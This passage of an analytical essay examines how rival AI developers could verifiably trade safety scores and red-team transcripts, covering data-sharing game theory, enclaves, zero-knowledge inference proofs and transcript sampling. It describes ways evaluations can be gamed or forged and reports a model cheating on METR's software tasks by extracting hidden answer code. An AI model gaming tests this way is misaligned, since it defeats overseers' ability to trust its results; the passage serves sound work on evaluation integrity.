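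Holding those 40 back gives Alpha a reason to produce more transcripts. Under full sharing, Alpha could produce no transcripts and still receive Beta's 100, whereas under the equal-amounts rule it would receive nothing. Each transcript that Alpha adds to its 60 also brings in one more of Beta's, so Alpha gains two for each one it produces until it reaches 100. Beta would gain nothing extra from Alpha by producing a 101st transcript.

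In the model, a participant collects *x* items at a cost of *c* each and holds *t* items after the exchange. Its payoff is *b*(*t*) − *cx*, where *b*(*t*) is the value it places on the items it holds. Each additional item is worth no more than the last. Alpha, which has the smaller holding, keeps collecting as long as another item is worth at least half its cost. Beta stops once another item is worth less than its full cost.

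Hakim and colleagues prove that a stable outcome always exists, in which no participant would gain by changing only its own amount. One stable outcome is at least as good for every participant as any other stable outcome. No other set of amounts under the rule would make one participant better off than in that outcome without making another worse off.

The rule prevents complete free-riding, but that doesn't mean everyone does more testing. In one of their examples, a participant wants ten items. It collects all ten if its partner collects none, but only five if its partner collects five, so it ends up with ten either way. Alpha and Beta might likewise each do less red-teaming than they would have done alone.

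The organiser also needs to know each participant's costs and needs in order to recommend amounts. Honest reporting is a stable strategy if the organiser can enforce its recommendations, or can at least exclude anyone who sends too little and give no credit for sending more. Without enforcement, a participant can gain by lying. In a counterexample from Hakim and colleagues, with Alpha and Beta as the participants, each item costs 1 to collect, Alpha gains 100 from having at least ten items, and Beta gains 20 from having at least eight. If both are honest, the organiser recommends that Alpha collect six and Beta four, and Alpha's payoff is 94. If Alpha pretends that it has no use for the data, the organiser tells Beta to collect all eight. Alpha then secretly collects five, swaps them for five of Beta's and gets 95, while Beta's payoff drops from 16 to 12. A contract that accepts only the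 agreed number of transcripts would prevent this.

The model assumes that items are interchangeable, genuine and don't overlap. These assumptions fit red-team transcripts poorly, because one new attack may be worth more than 900 routine refusals, and both companies' testers will have tried many of the same well-known jailbreaks. Counting transcripts also rewards padding. The assumptions fit tokens of model access somewhat better, at least when the two APIs allow the same kinds of test.

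It also leaves out competition, which *The Stability of Data Exchange in Competitive Markets* (Tang, Ray Chaudhury and colleagues, 2026) includes. In that paper's model, firms use shared data to improve their predictions, and customers choose between firms based on the quality of those predictions. Market shares add up to 100%, so if Alpha and Beta were alone in the market and cared only about market share, no trade could make both better off. They need some other reason to trade, such as preventing an accident that would hurt the whole industry.

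Alpha and Beta would have a reason to keep out a third developer, Gamma, even if Gamma had useful safety findings. In one example from Tang and colleagues, two firms that share all their data each get half the market, and each firm's share drops to a third when another firm joins the exchange. Tang and colleagues also ask when an exchange is stable, meaning that no group of firms would do better by leaving and trading only among themselves. If all customers choose the best product, a stable exchange always exists. If customers respond gradually to differences in quality, there may be none, because even a small improvement wins some customers, so firms will accept very unequal side deals. Sharing revenue equally within each group restores stability, but rival AI developers that did this would risk an antitrust case.

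A developer probably wins fewer customers with safety findings than with training data, so the conflict should be milder for misuse scores. It could still be serious for transcripts that also show how to build a better model.

### When silence reveals bad news

Alpha could refuse to trade, but Beta may draw a conclusion from the refusal. Grossman gives the example of a seller whose boxes hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number in each box and can't lie about it, but can be vague. If the seller labels a box as having at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes that it has exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If there is no label, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the true number.

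The same reasoning applies to a misuse score that Alpha can prove at no cost. If Alpha's model had given no harmful answers, Alpha would announce it, so silence implies that the model gave at least one. A developer whose model gave exactly one would then want to disclose that too, to avoid being assumed to have a worse score, and so on down to the worst possible score. Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who may conceal facts but can't misstate them. If the buyer assumes that anything the salesman leaves out is bad, the salesman's best strategy is full disclosure.

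If this worked well in practice, Alpha and Beta would hardly need a contract to exchange scores. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded 12 developers on their commitments to be open about evaluation results, and the grades ranged from 0% to 77%, with Anthropic at 77%, OpenAI at 64% and Google DeepMind at 43%. All 12 got 0% for committing to let outside evaluators report independently and without suppression. These grades measure promises rather than conduct, but they show little sign of unravelling.

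One explanation is that Beta often can't tell whether Alpha has a score to hide, because Alpha can say that it never ran the test. Milgrom's proof assumes that the buyer can detect withholding, that is, can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know".

The audience may also be too trusting. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which some participants could disclose private information to others or withhold it. Those participants disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many recipients weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. A rival's safety team would probably be more suspicious, but the developer's customers might not be.

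Beta is also a competitor, not a customer. Grossman's seller discloses good news because buyers will pay more for the apples. Alpha gets no such reward from Beta, so most of the pressure to disclose must come from customers or governments.

Alpha and Beta should still sign their agreement before either runs the other's test. If Alpha can see its score before deciding whether to trade, Beta will reasonably take a refusal as a sign of a bad score. By that point the agreement has named the test and the date, so Alpha can't easily claim that it never ran the test.

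### Disclosing only if the other side does

Unravelling can also fail because the proof reveals too much. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, adapt an example in which two countries are close to war over some territory. Country 2 may have a strong army, and if Country 1 knew this, it could avoid war by offering a better split. But inspectors assessing the army would also discover a weak point that Country 1 could attack, so Country 2 keeps them out even when its army is strong. If Country 1 then thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, the two countries go to war. Alpha faces a similar problem if the transcripts that show its model is safe also show what the model can do.

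DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution lets each player submit a commitment that depends on the other's. Alpha might commit to disclosing its information to Beta and acting as agreed if Beta has made the matching commitment, and otherwise to disclosing nothing and acting to limit Beta's payoff as much as possible. They prove that such commitments can support any achievable outcome in which each player expects at least as much as it could get if the others punished it and kept their secrets. This includes efficient outcomes, where no player could do better without another doing worse, in cases where being able to disclose unconditionally would not prevent war.

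But the commitments in this proof cover both the disclosure and what players do afterward. Country 1, for example, can bind itself not to attack the weak point. A fair exchange covers only the disclosure, so a smart contract can't give Alpha and Beta everything the theorem guarantees.

It also assumes that players can't disclose anything false, that they start with the same beliefs about how likely each possibility is, and that each can condition on the other's actual commitment. DiGiovanni and Clifton present the result as an ideal standard and acknowledge that today's institutions and AI systems lack the necessary transparency and ability to commit.

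They also show how computer programs could make these commitments by simulating each other. If Alpha's program discloses only if Beta's does, and Beta's discloses only if Alpha's does, each will go on simulating the other forever. They break the loop by having each program cooperate unconditionally with a small probability ε. A cheater can exploit this, but can gain at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the largest payoff in the game, or about 2% of that payoff when ε is 1%.

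Reading a rival's program might also reveal the secrets inside it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of both programs in a sealed box, where the copies can inspect each other but report only the agreed outputs. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents.

Alpha and Beta can avoid the loop more simply by submitting their goods and conditions to one place, which evaluates *F* and *G* once. But they need a third party they both trust to do the evaluation, and DiGiovanni and Clifton designed their commitments to work without one.

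## Proving that an evaluation result is genuine

One of Alpha's conditions was that Beta's score come with proof of how Beta produced it. The smart contract or an enclave could run the test, or Beta could run it on its own computers and attach a mathematical proof that it did so correctly.

### What has to be tied together

Call Beta's weights *W*, Alpha's questions *Q*, the scoring program *C* and the score *s*. Let *r* stand for everything else that affects the answers, such as the system prompt and the random numbers that the model uses to choose its words. Alpha needs to know that

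> *s* = *C*(*Q*, the answers of *W* to *Q* under *r*)

for the *W*, *Q*, *C* and *r* that the two developers fixed in advance.

If they leave any of these open, Beta can get a flattering score without miscalculating anything. It could use the weights of an older and tamer model, replace the 50 hardest questions with easy ones, or pick a scoring program that misses harmful answers written in French. It could also add a system prompt that makes its model refuse everything, though the model would fail the capability condition. Many tests use a second language model to judge the answers, so that model's weights need a hash too.

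Beta could make its model look safer by running the test several times with different random numbers and reporting only the best run. Suppose each of the 500 questions has a 3% chance of drawing a harmful answer on any one run. Beta's model would give 15 harmful answers on average, but the best of 20 runs would typically have about 8. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof system that prevents this kind of selection by deriving the random numbers from a value that the client supplies. Alpha could send Beta such a value after Beta has committed to its weights. Alternatively, the developers could agree that the model always picks the most likely next word, so that no random numbers are needed.

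The proof also has to keep Beta's weights secret and, ideally, Alpha's questions sealed, so that Alpha can use them again.

### Running the test inside the contract

The most literal approach is to have the smart contract run the model. Kurtulmus and Daniel (2018), in *Trustless Machine Learning Contracts*, did this on Ethereum with a protocol they called DanKu. They wrote it for a buyer who wants to pay for a trained model, but most of the work it does is evaluation:

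1. The buyer splits a dataset into small groups, attaches a random number to each group, publishes the hashes and locks a reward in the contract.
2. The contract randomly assigns some groups to training and the rest to testing. The buyer publishes only the training groups.
3. Competitors train models and submit their weights.
4. The buyer reveals the test groups. The contract checks them against the hashes, runs the models on them and records each model's accuracy.
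5. The contract pays whoever submitted the best model.

Every computer that maintains the blockchain can repeat the calculation, so nobody has to trust the buyer, the competitors or an auditor. Competitors can't train on the test because they submit their weights before the buyer reveals it. If the buyer never reveals it, the contract scores the models on the training data instead, so the buyer can't avoid paying by withholding the test.

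DanKu took the random numbers for this assignment from recent blocks, so a buyer who also helped produce blocks could discard any that gave an unwanted split. Kurtulmus and Daniel therefore limited the buyer to about five attempts. With 10 groups, two of them for testing, there are 45 possible splits, so five attempts give an 11% chance of getting the best one. With 30 groups, six of them for testing, there are 593,775 splits, and the chance drops below 0.001%. Alpha and Beta could use a similar draw to choose 500 questions from a larger pool.

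The protocol is now mainly of historical interest because it only worked for tiny networks. Ethereum limits how much computing a single transaction can do, and in January 2018 storing one kilobyte used about three-quarters of that limit. Kurtulmus and Daniel estimated that storing MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits smaller than 12 megabytes, would cost about $302,500. At that price, a language model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 gigabytes, would have cost about $104 million. Ethereum programs also couldn't handle fractions directly, so the model had to run on whole numbers.

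DanKu would make the weights and the test data public, so it would not suit Alpha and Beta even if storage were cheaper. Kurtulmus and Daniel suggested homomorphic encryption, a way to compute on data without decrypting it, but they left it out of the protocol and expected it to make the contract more expensive to run.

### Running the test inside an enclave

An enclave keeps its contents encrypted in memory and blocks the rest of the machine, including the operating system, from reading them. Attestation lets an outsider check what software is running inside it. As the enclave starts, the chip hashes the software being loaded and signs the hashes with a secret key, which never leaves the chip if the hardware works as intended. Anyone can check the signature with the manufacturer's public key.

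*Attestable Audits* uses this to test a model when the developer and the auditor don't trust each other. Applied to Alpha's test of Beta's model, the procedure would go like this:

1. Alpha and Beta agree on a public program to manage the test. Each builds it from the source code and notes its hash.
2. The enclave starts the program and creates a pair of keys, one public and one secret. It attests to the program's hash and the public key together.
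3. Both developers check the attestation. Beta then encrypts its weights so that only this enclave can read them, and Alpha does the same with its questions and scoring program.
4. The enclave decrypts everything and runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off area that stops a malicious model or scoring program from interfering with the rest.
5. The enclave outputs a single score. It signs an attestation that contains this score and the hashes of the weights, the questions and the scoring program.

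In the original design, the enclave publishes the final attestation in a public log. For Alpha and Beta, this would reveal the score, which is Beta's half of the trade, before the swap. Their enclave should instead attest to a commitment to the score and keep the score encrypted until then.

The limit on the output protects Beta's weights. Alpha's scoring program handles the model's answers inside the enclave. If it could also read the weights, it could hide parts of them in its result, but a number from 0 to 500 can carry only about 9 bits of information. If the program also returned 1,000 transcripts, it could hide far more in them, and Beta would have to examine the code much more carefully.

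The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which at the time had CPUs but not the GPUs that normally run language models. It tested Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model from Meta, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The researchers stored each of the model's weights in 4 bits instead of 16 so that it would fit into memory.

| | Enclave, 4 CPU cores | No enclave, 4 CPU cores | No enclave, 8 CPU cores | GPU, uncompressed model |
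|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers, knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

*Attestable Audits* reports that running the model in the enclave cost 21.7 times as much as running it on a GPU, but that figure matches the price of the 4-core machine without an enclave. With the enclave, the listed prices imply about 48 times. The enclave itself slowed the model by only about 10%, but it needed a larger machine, which roughly doubled the price. The rest of the extra cost came from the lack of a GPU.

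Even so, if Beta's model wrote 300 tokens in answer to each of the 700 questions, the test would take the prototype about 32 hours and cost only about $12. The more serious limitation is that the large model Beta actually wants to test would not fit in the prototype.

The attestation was accurate, but it also described a compressed copy of the model, which answered 51.4% of the knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model. Part of this gap came from answers that the scoring program couldn't parse, and without those the compressed copy scored 57.4%. The toxicity rates hardly differed. But suppose Beta's full model would answer 150 of the 200 capability questions correctly. If compression lowered its score by 7.5 percentage points, it would answer 135, and Beta would fail Alpha's threshold of 140 even though it had not cheated.

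*Attestable Audits* has an optional step in which the enclave itself compresses the large model and attests, using the hashes of both models, that the small one was made from the large one. Alpha would then know that the small model is a compressed copy, but not how differently the two behave on misuse questions, so the developers would need to compare them on some other test first or avoid compression.

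### GPU enclaves and the double-blind pilots

Avoiding compression generally requires GPUs. According to *Attestable Audits*, a finished system on GPUs with enclave support might cost only about five times as much as ordinary inference. Nvidia's H100 had such support in 2025, but the paper noted that this support did not extend across multiple GPUs, and the largest models need many. Nvidia designed its later Blackwell chips to protect the links between GPUs as well.

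Google's double-blind pilot shows that GPU enclaves can already run a commercial model. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes two tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In the first, the auditing organisation AVERI used unreleased prompts from the benchmarking group MLCommons. In the second, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts. Each side used OpenMined's software, PySyft, to submit its confidential code and files, approve the other side's, and run the test. The evaluators could not see Gemini's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the model's responses.

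OpenMined reports that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had already run a similar test in 2024, using PySyft across their own computers but with no secret material. The model was GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019, and the questions came from a public biology dataset. The trial revealed remaining problems with security and ease of use.

Alpha and Beta could copy much of the 2026 arrangement, but the model tested there, Flash-Lite, is one of Google's smaller ones, and the evaluators had no models of their own at stake. The machines were also in Google's cloud, so Google owned the hardware used to attest to the result of a test on its own model. Isaac and colleagues present the enclave as an addition to the contracts and no-logging rules that already protected outside testers' prompts. That combination may well be enough for Singapore's institute, but Alpha, as Beta's rival,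 has more reason to ask what a company can do to an enclave it owns.

### What the owner of the machine can do

Enclaves protect much better against remote intruders than against people with physical access to the hardware. BadRAM, an attack published in 2025 that *Attestable Audits* cites, defeated the attestation of AMD's enclaves. It required brief physical access to the machine's memory modules. AMD responded with firmware updates.

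Later that year, researchers published TEE.fail, which extracted the secret keys that sign attestations on Intel's server processors. With those keys, an attacker could sign a valid-looking attestation for a program that had never run in an enclave. Nvidia's GPU enclaves rely on the processor's attestation, so the attack undermined them too. The attacker needed physical access to the server and full control of its operating system. Intel and AMD replied that they had not designed the enclaves to prevent physical attacks. Nvidia's declared protection for the H100 also excludes sophisticated physical attacks, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*.

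Beta has this kind of access to any server in its own data centre, along with skilled engineers and plenty of time. It could change the number of harmful answers from 15 to 5 and sign the result, or read Alpha's sealed questions. After a firmware update in April, Alpha still would not know whether the score it accepted in March was real. Alpha should therefore treat an attestation from Beta's own machine as evidence, not proof. It is still stronger evidence than Beta's word, because forging one requires a deliberate and fairly elaborate fraud that several employees would probably know about.

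Moving the test to Alpha's machine would be worse. Alpha could try to extract Beta's weights, which are worth far more than 500 questions, so Beta would refuse. That leaves a machine that neither can physically access, such as one in a commercial cloud. The cloud company would still have physical access, and several of the largest cloud companies build AI models themselves or have invested in developers that do.

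The developers could also run the test on enclaves from two different manufacturers and compare the scores. Beta would then have to break both enclaves to forge matching scores. But each enclave would hold the questions and the weights, so breaking either one would be enough to steal them. *Attestable Audits* acknowledges this trade-off. If Beta mainly worries about theft and Alpha about forgery, they will disagree about whether a second enclave is an improvement.

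### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the hardware. Beta can run its model on its own machines, and Alpha can check the result on an ordinary computer.

A language model computes its answer through billions of additions and multiplications, plus some more complicated steps that a prover can replace with lookups in a fixed table. Beta first publishes a commitment to its weights, then runs the model, records the intermediate numbers and commits to those too. The numbers must satisfy an enormous set of equations. For example, a given output must equal the sum of certain products, and a given value must appear in the table.

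The proof system turns the lists of numbers into polynomials and checks the equations at random points, because checking them one by one would take Alpha as long as running the model and would reveal the weights. Two different one-variable polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. If the degree is 2²⁰, or about a million, and the random point comes from a set of 2¹²⁴, a false polynomial passes with a probability of at most 2⁻¹⁰⁴. Real systems combine many such checks, and Solberg calculates a total error of 2⁻¹⁰³ for Sable's interactive proof.

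Beta must not know the random points in advance. The usual solution is to compute them by hashing everything Beta has already committed to, so changing any number also changes the points. Hashing also lets Beta make the proof without Alpha being online. To make the proof zero-knowledge, the system masks the values it reveals with random numbers, so Alpha learns that the equations hold and nothing else about the weights.

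For speed, Sable uses arithmetic that wraps around to zero at about 2.1 billion. This makes cheating possible, because a wrong total that differs from the right one by exactly one full cycle looks identical. Solberg's design prevents this by limiting the size of every intermediate number so that no total can wrap around. The number of table lookups can also exceed 2.1 billion, which would make the usual lookup check unsound, so Sable splits them into smaller batches.

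The arithmetic also has to be exact, but in ordinary inference GPUs round fractions at every step. The result then depends on the order of the additions, which can change with how many requests the GPU is handling at once. If one word comes out differently, every later word may too. Sable and similar systems therefore prove the output of a whole-number version of the model, so Alpha again gets a result about a modified copy. Solberg compared the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, with the original on a standard text. The most likely next word was the same in both versions at 86.3% of positions. On two newer Qwen models, the whole-number versions scored up to 1.6 percentage points lower on a knowledge test and up to 1.7 points lower on school mathematics.

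### From toy models to 400 billion parameters

By 2024, researchers had proposed proving whole evaluations this way using ezkl, a public toolkit that automatically converts a model into equations. The method was practical only for small models. *NanoZK* (2026) reports that ezkl could not go beyond a transformer block of width 512 on a computer with 64 gigabytes of memory, and large language models are often ten or more times as wide. In 2025, *Attestable Audits* described the approach as orders of magnitude slower than enclaves.

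More specialised systems did better. zkLLM, from 2024, could handle models with up to 13 billion parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured it on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, where a proof took 388 seconds to make and 2.4 seconds to check. Qu, Sun and colleagues designed zkGPT to catch providers that secretly substitute a smaller model to save money. According to Solberg, zkGPT needs about 22 seconds on a CPU for the much smaller GPT-2.

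In 2026 the size of the models and the speed of the proofs both increased sharply. A company called Attestable, which is not the source of the *Attestable Audits* paper, reported 53 tokens per second on a 31-billion-parameter model in August, according to noze. On 2 November Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) announced FlashProve, which the company developed with outside academics. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives its main figures:

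- It proves replies from Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for any one token.
- It processes about 110 tokens per second on a single H100 GPU.
- A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes up about 19 megabytes, and a 24-thread computer checks it in about 17 seconds.
- It uses 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference.

Sable, which followed the same month, takes 92.5 seconds on one GPU to prove a 4,096-token sequence from Qwen2.5-32B. That is about 41 to 50 times as long as computing the sequence, and it costs 6.4 cents. Proving 700 such sequences would take Beta 18 hours on one GPU and cost about $45. Cost is no longer a good reason for a large developer to refuse, at least for a test with short answers. Tests in which a model works for hours on a software task produce millions of tokens, and neither system has been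 demonstrated on contexts anywhere near that long. The longest in Solberg's paper is 16,384 tokens.

Sable isn't zero-knowledge, however. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights, and Alpha would have that many after 27 rounds of a 700-question test. The paper recommends the current version for open-weight models, whose weights are already public. FlashProve does hide the weights.

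FlashProve has a different gap, which matters more for a misuse test than for most other uses. Solberg notes that FlashProve accepts a truncated reply as a valid shorter one. If Beta's model began an answer with a polite sentence and then gave instructions for a cyberattack, Beta could submit only the polite sentence with a valid proof, and the scoring program would mark it as harmless. Sable prevents this by proving that the model stopped where its own stopping rules require. A FlashProve proof also covers only the next token by default. An optional policy checks every token in a stored reply, but against a looser standard than whether each was the model's top choice.

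The checking program also has to be correct. Anthropic's team used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that the FlashProve protocol is sound and hides what it should. But Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all describe the same system. Alpha could run both the fast checking program and a slower one the team released, which is written in Lean and gave the same result as the fast one on every test proof.

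Other researchers are trying to avoid the modified copy or the heavy computation. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) aims to prove replies from a model exactly as its provider normally runs it, including rounding. One proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time, so the method is still far from handling a model the size of Beta's. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* instead checks only a sampled path through the network. Committing to the whole calculation takes 5.8 milliseconds, and the client can check the sample in about 12. However, the proof includes the actual weights along that path, so each check would reveal a little more of a secret model.

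### What the proof would leave Alpha and Beta to solve

A zero-knowledge proof hides Beta's weights from Alpha, but Beta still sees Alpha's questions, because it has to run its model on them. As in DanKu, Beta could commit to its weights before Alpha reveals the questions, and then run the test. This order stops Beta from training the committed model on the questions, but Beta can still use them to prepare its next model, so Alpha has to write a new test for every trade. Alpha could limit how many questions each trade exposes by writing 5,000 and revealing a random 500 each time.

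FlashProve and Sable also prove replies, not scores. To check the proofs, Alpha would have to see all 700 of Beta's answers, and the answers to a misuse test reveal much more than the number 15. To keep them hidden, Beta would also have to prove that the agreed scoring program gives 15 when run on those answers. This is fairly simple if the program looks for a fixed phrase, but if the judge is another large language model, Beta has to prove that model's computation too.

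| | Contract runs the test | Enclave runs the test | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of model demonstrated | Tiny networks | A commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 400 billion parameters |
| Cost compared with ordinary inference | Prohibitive for language models | About 48 times on CPUs, perhaps 5 on GPUs | About 40 to 95 times |
| Are Alpha's questions hidden from Beta? | No | Yes, unless someone breaks the hardware | No |
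| Are Beta's weights hidden from Alpha? | No | Yes, unless someone breaks the hardware | Yes with FlashProve, not with Sable |
| What Alpha must trust | The blockchain | The chip maker and whoever holds the machine | The mathematics and the checking program |

An enclave on a machine outside both companies is probably the best choice today for trading scores on sealed tests, since it is the only option here that keeps both the questions and the weights secret. If the developers can't agree on a host, a zero-knowledge proof is better than an attestation from Beta's own data centre, provided Alpha is willing to use up its questions and Beta to show its answers.

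Alpha and Beta could also combine enclave attestation with zero-knowledge proofs. The enclave would run the whole test and attest to a commitment to each answer and its grade. Alpha would then pick 100 of the 500 misuse questions at random, and Beta would reveal those answers with a zero-knowledge proof for each. If Beta had forged the attestation and altered 10 answers, Alpha would have about a 90% chance of catching at least one. Alpha would use up only 100 questions instead of 500. However, the enclave would have to run the same whole-number version of the model that the proofs use, or unaltered answers would also fail the check.

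## Checking audit data and judging what a genuine result shows

Proofs and enclaves can tie a score to a particular model and test, but they help less with Beta's 1,000 red-team transcripts, whose value depends on their content. A matching hash shows only that Alpha has the file Beta committed to, and that file could still contain 1,000 irrelevant conversations.

Karapapas and colleagues separate three things that a buyer of data wants to know: whether the seller holds the keys, whether the keys open the files on offer, and whether the files are worth having. Cryptography can prove the first, but the buyer has to open and inspect some of the files to check the other two.

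A hash is especially weak evidence when only the seller has seen the goods. The buyer of a popular film could get the right hash from the studio or from earlier customers. Ersoy, Genç and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Exchange for Unique Digital Goods*, point out that the buyer of goods made for one person can't do this and would have to trust the seller's description. Beta's transcripts have the same problem. Ersoy and colleagues' protocol, FairDEx, uses a sample of the goods as the description instead. It costs about 600,000 gas (the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation), 30% less than the best earlier design, and the cost doesn't grow with the size of the file.

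### Sampling the transcripts

Karapapas and colleagues designed their sampling protocol for a sale. If Alpha were buying Beta's transcripts, it would go like this:

1. Beta encrypts each transcript with a separate key and stores the encrypted files online. It also writes a manifest, a list of where each file is and how to check its key.
2. Beta registers an encrypted link to the manifest with the smart contract, along with a zero-knowledge proof that it holds all the keys. Only Alpha can read the link.
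3. Alpha checks that the files are available and deposits the price in the contract.
4. Alpha reveals a random number that it committed to earlier. The contract combines this number with Beta's link and a session number to choose 50 transcripts.
5. Beta reveals the keys to those 50, and Alpha reads them.
6. Alpha approves the sale or rejects it. If it does neither before the deadline, the contract treats this as a rejection.
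7. After an approval, Beta reveals the other 950 keys. The contract checks each one and pays Beta, or refunds Alpha if Beta misses the deadline.

Beta can't move its worst transcripts out of the sample, because it has to register the whole batch before it learns which ones the contract will choose. In a barter, Alpha and Beta would each sample the other's batch and then swap the remaining keys.

If *m* of the *N* transcripts are worthless and Alpha reads *k* of them, the chance that it finds at least one worthless transcript is

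> *P* = 1 − C(*N* − *m*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The fraction is the share of possible samples that contain only good transcripts. With 1,000 transcripts, of which 50 are worthless, a sample of 50 gives Alpha about a 93% chance.

| Transcripts Alpha reads | Chance of finding a worthless one if there are 50 | If there are 10 |
|---|---|---|
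| 20 | 65% | 18% |
| 50 | 93% | 40% |
| 100 | Over 99% | 65% |

The formula counts files, so Beta could cheat by dividing the transcripts unevenly among them. If it put 400 worthless transcripts into one file and each of the other 600 into its own, a sample of 50 files would include the worthless file only about 8% of the time. Alpha should insist on one transcript per file.

Dull transcripts are harder to judge, because honest red-teaming also produces plenty of routine refusals, so one dull transcript isn't evidence of cheating. Suppose Beta truthfully says that 20 of its 1,000 transcripts contain new attacks. A sample of 50 would miss all 20 about 35% of the time, and Alpha then couldn't tell the honest batch from one with no new attacks. Sampling is good at catching a batch that is mostly junk but poor at confirming that a batch contains a few valuable transcripts.

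Sampling also doesn't show that the conversations took place. Beta could use a language model to invent 1,000 convincing transcripts, and every one in the sample would look fine. To rule this out, Alpha would need an attestation or a proof that the committed model wrote the answers.

### What sampling gives away

In the other 65% of cases, Alpha would read at least one new attack before deciding whether to trade. It would keep what it learned even if it rejected the batch, so a cancelled trade would no longer leave both sides with nothing new.

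Alpha could also start one exchange after another, reading a different sample each time and never approving the sale. With 50 random transcripts per attempt, it would on average have read about half the batch after 14 attempts and 90% after 45. Karapapas and colleagues acknowledge that buyers can sample repeatedly in this way, and suggest non-refundable sampling fees, deposits, reputation systems or arbitration.

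More simply, Alpha and Beta could leave out the session number, which changes the sample at each attempt, and draw one sample per batch. Repeated attempts would then show Alpha the same 50 transcripts. Alpha could still ask a friendly company to request its own sample, but there are few large AI developers, and Beta can choose which ones to deal with.

A preview could replace some of the sampling. *Public Channel-Based Fair Exchange Protocols with Advertising* (2025) describes an artist who shows buyers a short, low-quality preview of a picture. The preview doesn't guarantee that the artist has the full picture, so the paper studies exchanges in which the preview must correspond to the full asset. Beta's preview might list the topic, length and outcome of each transcript, with a proof that an agreed program produced the list from the committed files. Alpha could check all 1,000 entries without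 reading any attack in full. But the list would show where Beta's model is weak, so Beta may prefer to reveal 50 complete transcripts.

### Reporting only the favourable results

In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) recommends reading a safety test like any other experiment, by asking what it measured and what claims that supports. In Beta's case, a proof can establish that a particular model gave 15 harmful answers to Alpha's 500 questions under the agreed settings. But Alpha wants to know whether Beta's strongest model is hard to misuse, and a true score may not answer that question.

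One reason is that Beta may have had several scores to choose from. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people vote between two anonymous answers. The site let a few companies, including Meta, Google and Amazon, test several versions of a model privately and submit only the score they preferred. In a simulation, testing 10 versions raised the best score by about 100 points, roughly enough to raise a model's share of votes from 50% to 64%. The researchers also entered several versions of their own and found that this could give an advantage even when the versions were identical.

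A developer can also choose how to count the results. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tried to measure how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol can complete half the time, with length measured in the hours a skilled human would need. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted these attempts as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

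The best remedy is to register everything before testing. Alpha and Beta can give the contract a hash of a document that lists the tests, model versions, number of runs and counting rules. Each would then notice if a result was missing. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues registered three hypotheses about their method for forecasting how often OpenAI's models would misbehave after release. One was that the forecasts would beat assuming no change from the previous model. The results did not support this hypothesis, and the registration made that hard to leave out.

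Registration determines which number Beta reports, but the number may still be a poor measure. METR had a standard rule of counting cheating as failure and still didn't consider 11.3 hours a robust result. Beta could also try ten versions on its own misuse questions before registering the best one. Alpha's sealed questions make this less useful, because a version that got lucky on Beta's test probably won't get lucky again on Alpha's. But if the chosen version is safer, it will also do better on Alpha's test, even if Beta's staff use a different version.

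### Too little effort to draw out harmful answers

A low misuse score may mean that the model is safe or that the test was too weak to draw out misuse. Researchers use "elicitation" to mean drawing out what a model can do, for example by rewording a request, allowing more time for reasoning or providing tools. Beta has little reason to do this well on a test where every success makes its own model look worse.

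Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how much elicitation matters for a different ability, telling a test from real use. They showed models transcripts and asked, in various wordings, whether each came from a test. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect answers score 1. Earlier researchers had chosen five wordings that worked well with GPT-4.1 and used them on every model. Li and colleagues found that this underestimated some models' AUROC by up to 0.08. Prompts that worked well on one model could do little better than guessing on another.

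As the recipient, Alpha has the strongest motive to write a demanding test, but it has never used Beta's unreleased model, so its prompts may suit its own model better than Beta's. Independent evaluators have a similar problem. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that these evaluators often get limited access, information and time.

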